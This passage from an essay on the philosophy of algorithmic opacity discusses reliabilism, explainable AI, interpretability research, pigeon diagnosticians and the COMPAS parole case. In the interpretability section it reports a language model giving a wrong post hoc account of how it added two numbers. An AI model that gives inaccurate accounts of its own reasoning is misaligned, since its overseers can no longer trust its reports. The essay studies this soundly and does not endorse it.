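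Alvarado's alternative is to treat a simulation as a scientific instrument, like a telescope. Even if the laws of optics are beyond doubt, they don't show that a particular lens is well made, and scientists accepted early telescopes only after they had passed sceptical tests. Likewise, he says, trust in a simulation should rest on established theory, empirical evidence and good engineering practice. He also expects the people who use an instrument to understand how it arrives at its results. Opacity makes this understanding very hard to achieve, and Alvarado accepts that simulations may turn out not to qualify as scientific instruments.

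### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism adapts Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Ben doesn't know about the rounding in Ana's program, but on this view, if the program nearly always gives the right total, his belief in the total is justified. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls this an externalist epistemology, because the justification doesn't depend on what anyone can show about the algorithm's inner workings. Durán first developed the theory for simulations and here extends it to other algorithms.

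People still need some way to tell which algorithms are reliable. Durán proposes three types of *reliability indicator*:

- **Technical performance** covers how well people specified, coded, tested and maintained the algorithm, along with its accuracy and its tolerance of new conditions.
- **Computer-based scientific practice** covers how the algorithm puts scientific concepts, models and theories to work.
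- **Social construction of reliability** covers whether scientists and other communities accept the algorithm after debate, experiments and attempts to replicate its results.

The list overlaps heavily with Alvarado's theory, evidence and engineering practice, so he and Durán would probably approve of many of the same programs. They disagree about whether these are enough to justify a program's results when nobody can follow its inner workings.

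In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) names three problems for the theory. The first concerns the properties that are supposed to make an algorithm reliable and "warrant transmission", or how justification passes from one thing to another. Alvarado had already argued that sound components do not guarantee a sound simulation. Reliability indicators seem open to a similar objection. Indicators such as a team's careful testing or a theory's strong confirmation describe the team or the theory, so a reliabilist has to explain how they support belief in a particular output.

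Alvarado holds that "endogenous features", presumably features of the artifact itself as opposed to its record or reputation, are indispensable to the reliability of artifacts. A mercury thermometer shows why they might matter. It works because mercury expands evenly as it warms, and it stops working at about −39 °C because mercury freezes. A user who knew what was in the tube could predict this limit, even though years of correct readings in a mild climate would not reveal it.

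The remaining problem is opacity about errors. A reliable process makes few errors, so if nobody can find out how often a program goes wrong, nobody can establish that it is reliable. An externalist can reply that, to be justified, Ben's belief needs only to come from a reliable process, whether or not anyone knows the process is reliable. This is a fair defense of Ben's belief, but it doesn't help a scientist choosing between two programs. The scientist has to know which one is reliable, and can learn this from random trials only within the limits already described.

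### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys raised a related challenge in a 2020 talk on why reliabilism does not suit neural networks. In his example, the police use an algorithm to identify suspects from photographs. It is almost always right, but then it makes one egregious mistake and identifies an innocent person. Its success rate has hardly changed, but Humphreys thinks people should stop regarding it as reliable, because the seriousness of errors matters as well as their number. He called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

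Durán takes the challenge seriously and offers a different remedy for each of several causes of error. If the error might be a random glitch, the remedy is to run the algorithm again under similar conditions. An error that recurs is almost certainly systematic, but one that doesn't may be bad luck and not count against the algorithm. This test can mislead, because a permanent flaw in the code may cause an error only when two processes happen to coincide, which may not happen in the second run.

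If conditions have changed, Durán recommends suspending trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the algorithm. For example, a face-recognition system that worked well before the COVID-19 pandemic may fail on people in masks while remaining reliable for bare faces.

Sometimes people have relied on the wrong indicator from the start. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang presented a neural network that they said could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 95% accuracy. Durán denies that this accuracy made the network reliable. It came almost entirely from matching facial features between two sets of photographs, and the network used no concept or theory of criminality. He would replace the indicator with one that excludes facial features and draws on social, psychological or economic theories of crime. Like Alvarado, Durán wants more than success in tests in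 this case, since his verdict also depends on knowing what the network responds to, which is a feature of the network itself.

When an indicator is missing altogether, Durán relies on scientific and public debate, which can override earlier judgements about an algorithm. His example is software that flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. He admits that his conditions probably won't cover every case, but he suspects that Humphreys is asking for more certainty than any theory of justification can provide. His suspicion seems right where a single error is concerned, since every method of identifying suspects sometimes picks out an innocent person.

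Durán wrote this defence against Humphreys and does not discuss Alvarado's objections in it. He assumes that good indicators confer reliability and considers only what to do when one of them fails, so he leaves the problem of warrant transmission unanswered. On endogenous features, he concedes at least part of Alvarado's point when he discusses the criminality network. He has most to offer on errors, but his remedies apply only after someone has noticed a serious mistake, and they work only if someone can trace it to its cause. Durán himself quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's complaint that when deep learning gives a wrong result, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong".

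## What explainable AI can and cannot repair

Researchers in explainable AI try to provide the clue that Pearl finds missing. Some build models simple enough for people to follow. Others keep an opaque model and explain its outputs afterwards, or *post hoc*. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) describes building simple models as avoiding the black box problem and post hoc explanation as trying to solve it.

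### Two ways to refuse a loan

Suppose a bank gives applicants one point for every $10,000 of yearly income, subtracts two for each recent missed payment, and lends to anyone with at least three points. Carla earns $40,000 and recently missed one payment, so she has two points and the bank refuses her. She can check the sum and see that she would have qualified with an income of $50,000 or with no recent missed payments.

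Carla can follow the whole calculation, but it doesn't include every epistemically relevant element. She doesn't know why a missed payment costs two points, how often past borrowers with her score failed to repay, or whether the bank copied her record correctly.

Now suppose the bank uses a neural network with hundreds of inputs. LIME, a common post hoc method, makes many slightly altered copies of Carla's application, runs them through the network and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula serve as the explanation.

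Such a formula can fit quite well and still mislead. Suppose the network refuses people only if they have missed a payment *and* live in a certain district, and both are true of Carla. Let *m* be 1 for a missed payment and *d* be 1 for the district, and let an output of 1 mean refusal. The network gives 1 when *m* and *d* are both 1, and 0 for the other three combinations. If all four combinations count equally, the best-fitting formula that just adds up the two factors is:

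refusal = −0.25 + 0.5*m* + 0.5*d*

For Carla this gives 0.75, fairly close to 1. She would conclude that a missed payment counts against everybody, when it counts only against people in her district. The explanation omits the role of the district, which matters a great deal to whether anyone should accept the decision. It also omits everything the points system left unknown, such as whether her record is correct.

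Post hoc explanations can still expose a bad model. The University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, an article about Alvarado's work, mentions a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the program badly in 2016 to test LIME. They showed its answers to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and ten of them trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the photographs had influenced the answers, only three did.

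### Explanations for different audiences

Zednik starts from Humphreys's definition of opacity, which is relative to an agent. He takes an element to be relevant to someone if she can cite it to explain what the system did, so different people need different elements. He borrows a list of roles from Richard Tomsett and colleagues, who also use a loan system as their example. A bank teller needs to know what kind of information goes into each field and which output to pass on. An engineer who wants to improve the system has to find the parameters or internal representations to change. The list also includes the applicant and the regulator who checks for discrimination.

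Zednik then matches these people with questions from David Marr's work in cognitive science about what a system does, why and how it does it, and where in its machinery this happens. An explanation succeeds if it answers the question matched to the person's role.

This gives Humphreys' definition a standard of relevance that doesn't depend on what the user happens to be interested in. A network doesn't become transparent to an engineer when she loses interest in it, because her job still requires her to know how it works. But the standard covers only what a person needs to know to do her job, and a bank teller can do hers well even if nobody at the bank knows whether the system's predictions are any good. The system would then be transparent to her without giving her a reason to believe its predictions.

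In *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, Alvarado (2023) argues that AI differs from other technologies because people design it mainly for epistemic contexts such as inquiry, to work on epistemic content such as data, through epistemic operations such as prediction and analysis. He wants a narrower category than "anything that helps people acquire knowledge", because that would include a laboratory's coffee maker. His 2022 preprint made the stronger claim that AI is "exclusively and intrinsically" designed to enhance people as knowers. The published version uses "primarily", which is easier to defend because companies also use AI to sell things.

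The ethicist Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and argued that they could accept opaque AI too. Alvarado answers that this depends on who is talking to whom. A patient might accept a treatment that nobody can explain, especially in a crisis, but a doctor who consults a radiologist expects reasons. His classification suggests a further answer. Aspirin works if the headache goes away, but a doctor has to decide whether to believe a prediction. Alvarado also holds that if people trust AI at all, they should trust it only as a source of knowledge, and he leaves open whether it deserves that trust.

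These reasons for wanting explanations don't imply that explanations must fail. In the aspirin case, Alvarado agrees with Zednik that the audience matters. The stronger conclusion follows only if some opacity is agent-independent, as Alvarado argues elsewhere. Fitting an explanation to its audience could not remove such opacity, because the audience's limitations don't cause it. If the bank wrote one explanation for Carla and another for the regulator, the same elements would be missing from both.

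Zednik can accept this. He says that better techniques let people use their limited time and computing power more efficiently, which reduces what they can't know, but that some systems may stay opaque whatever anyone does. In *Opacity as a feature, not a flaw*, Herrera Triguero and Calderón Cuadrado plan for that outcome. They propose to reduce accidental opacity first, and to govern what remains through explanations suited to each role and through accountable institutions.

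### Looking inside a language model

How much opacity would remain is partly an empirical question. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Each of its units, called features, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, and the researchers traced how the features influenced one another in producing an answer.

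Researchers asked a language model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their trace led from Dallas to features for Texas and then to Austin. To test the middle step, they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". When the model added 36 and 59, they found that one route estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. This post hoc explanation was wrong, and the researchers could tell only because they had traced the computation.

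These results count against one version of Alvarado's claim. Better tools let researchers remove some of the opacity that comes from lacking an interpretation of a network's internal patterns, without changing the model. To that extent, this opacity depended on what people were able to do, even though it had looked like a good candidate for the kind that no change in the agent would remove.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The other prompts may need better tools, or what the model does may have no description short enough for anyone to use. As with path complexity, tracing how the model produced one answer doesn't show how it handles untraced inputs.

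### Pigeons and radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "we should stop training radiologists" because networks would read scans better than they would. In *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?*, Alvarado (2022) asks whether people would say the same if a pigeon were as accurate as the networks.

Pigeons can do some of this work. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues showed birds images of breast tissue and gave them food for pecking the correct one of two coloured buttons, one for benign and one for malignant. The birds' accuracy on microscope slides rose from 50% to 85% in 15 days. It was also 85% on slides they had never seen, so they had not merely memorised the answers.

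When the researchers also pooled the votes of four birds, a randomly chosen malignant slide got more votes for cancer than a randomly chosen benign one about 99% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for single birds was between 73% and 85%. These birds had already trained on all the slides in the test, which makes the 99% less impressive.

Mammograms were harder. Birds that had learned to spot tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer, were right about 72% of the time on new images. The birds took weeks to learn the training images of masses, which even trained radiologists find difficult to classify. On new images of masses, they scored 50% on the first day and 44% over the next four, no better than guessing. These results contradict the opening of the University of Oregon article, which says that pigeons can quickly learn to detect cancerous masses on x-rays.

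Alvarado argues that even if a pigeon were more accurate than a radiologist, cheaper, and better at prediction, people would not have enough reason to trust it the way Hinton suggests they should trust a network. So these qualities aren't enough to justify that trust in a network either. He adds that nobody has established that the networks are reliable, and that doing so faces fundamental challenges.

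The comparison works against Hinton, but it may persuade partly because people doubt the pigeons' accuracy. Most people would expect a pigeon to fail on some unfamiliar kind of scan, as these pigeons did on masses. A flock with a long, nearly perfect record would be more like the boxes with blinking lights. People could reasonably consult it, but they would still need radiologists to notice when it started getting things wrong.

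Doctors can also use the technology without being replaced by it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI Will Reshape Radiology*, about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. Some of them draft reports or alert doctors to urgent images, but a doctor still has to decide what to make of the output.

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that such a doctor can lack knowledge even if the system is reliable. In their example, an opaque system predicts a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. The doctor has evidence that it generally works, but he can't check this output, the system might be malfunctioning, and the stakes are high. They say that he is lucky if his belief is true, and that luck is incompatible with knowledge.

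Schmidt and colleagues rely on a version of the safety condition, which says that a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false. Someone who happens to look at a stopped clock at the right moment doesn't meet this condition. But if the doctor's system is working well, his belief does meet it in the ordinary sense. They therefore judge how easily he could be wrong *relative to his own perspective*, from which he can't rule out a malfunction. Their argument depends on this addition, so a reader who rejects it need not accept the conclusion.

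The argument may also rule out too much. Doctors seldom check the machine that measures a patient's potassium, yet few people would deny that they know the level. A defender would probably reply that a laboratory can repeat a potassium test within the hour, while a prediction of recurrence may take years to check. Even if the argument succeeds, it is compatible with computational reliabilism, because a belief can be justified without being knowledge. An explanation would improve the doctor's position if it helped him catch malfunctions, for instance by showing that the system had read the tumour's size in centimetres instead of millimetres.

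### Reasons that other people can check

Scientists depend on one another's work and can't repeat all of it. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, defends the common view that they therefore need to trust one another, not just rely on one another. A colleague who fakes data betrays them, which a broken microscope can't do. Relying on an instrument is acceptable as long as someone understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that nobody can do this for essentially opaque AI.

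Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can't list everything that influenced her judgement, but she can point to amyloid plaques on the scan and cite her training and record. Peters thinks explainable AI can offer similar public reasons by highlighting the features that mattered most and reporting how the model was trained and how accurate it is.

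Koskinen objected that these explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations, which don't let researchers check whether individual classifications are acceptable. Peters answers that developers can test the explanations by masking the highlighted part of an image to see whether the output changes, or by comparing what several methods highlight. No single test is foolproof, but he says scientists' own accounts of their reasoning aren't either.

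Masking a feature can show that it mattered, but can't rule out that other features mattered too. In Carla's case, deleting the missed payment would reverse the decision without revealing that her district also played a role. Peters accepts that explanations will be incomplete and asks only that they be faithful enough for the purpose.

His example works because plaques are evidence of Alzheimer's disease whatever the neuroradiologist was thinking, and another doctor can see them on the scan. If the region a network highlights contains plaques, that doctor has the same reason for the diagnosis. But if the network has picked up a pattern that no expert recognises, the highlighting only shows where to look. So Peters seems right about cases in which AI finds what people already know how to assess, but Koskinen has the better argument when AI goes beyond that, which is often why scientists wanted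 to use it.

### Glenn Rodriguez's parole

People also need reasons for decisions made about them. In *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, Symons and Alvarado (2022) use the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea that someone can be wronged specifically as a knower. In *testimonial* injustice, others give a person's word too little credit because of her social position. In *hermeneutical* injustice, unfair social conditions keep a person from understanding or describing a harm done to her. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, victims had trouble explaining what was wrong.

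Their main case is Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner with a model record of rehabilitation. The parole board turned him down, citing his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker treats the weights of the inputs as a trade secret. Rodriguez compared his score and questionnaire with those of other prisoners and worked out that one answer, which an evaluator had filled in, was probably responsible for his score. His supervisor agreed and wrote to ask for a reassessment, but nothing changed.

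Symons and Alvarado see hermeneutical injustice in the obstacles that kept Rodriguez from understanding what had happened to him. They add that the prison system harmed the supervisor's standing by trusting the score over his word. The board members couldn't inspect the program either, but they had chosen to use it and weren't subject to its results, so Symons and Alvarado don't count the harm to them as an injustice.

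It is less clear whether an *accurate* score can wrong someone in this way. According to the University of Oregon article, Alvarado thinks harm can occur even when an algorithm is better than a person at a task. But the 2022 paper describes a dean who prefers a software ranking to a department head's opinion of an art historian. According to the paper, the department head suffers no epistemic harm if the software is the better judge.

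The two positions are compatible if they concern different wrongs. Believing a better judge over a worse one does not wrong the worse one. But even if Rodriguez's score had been correct, he could still have had no means of understanding or contesting it. Accuracy is also an average, so a program that is right about 90% of prisoners may be wrong about one because somebody ticked the wrong box. That prisoner may be a more reliable source than the program on which answer was right. A board that won't listen to him because the program is usually right gives his word too little credit.

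Much of this opacity could easily have been removed. Symons and Alvarado trace the injustice to trade secrecy. If the company had published the weights, Rodriguez could have found out in an afternoon which answer on the form was decisive. A post hoc explanation that listed the most influential answers might also have been enough. He would still have needed a board willing to correct the form.
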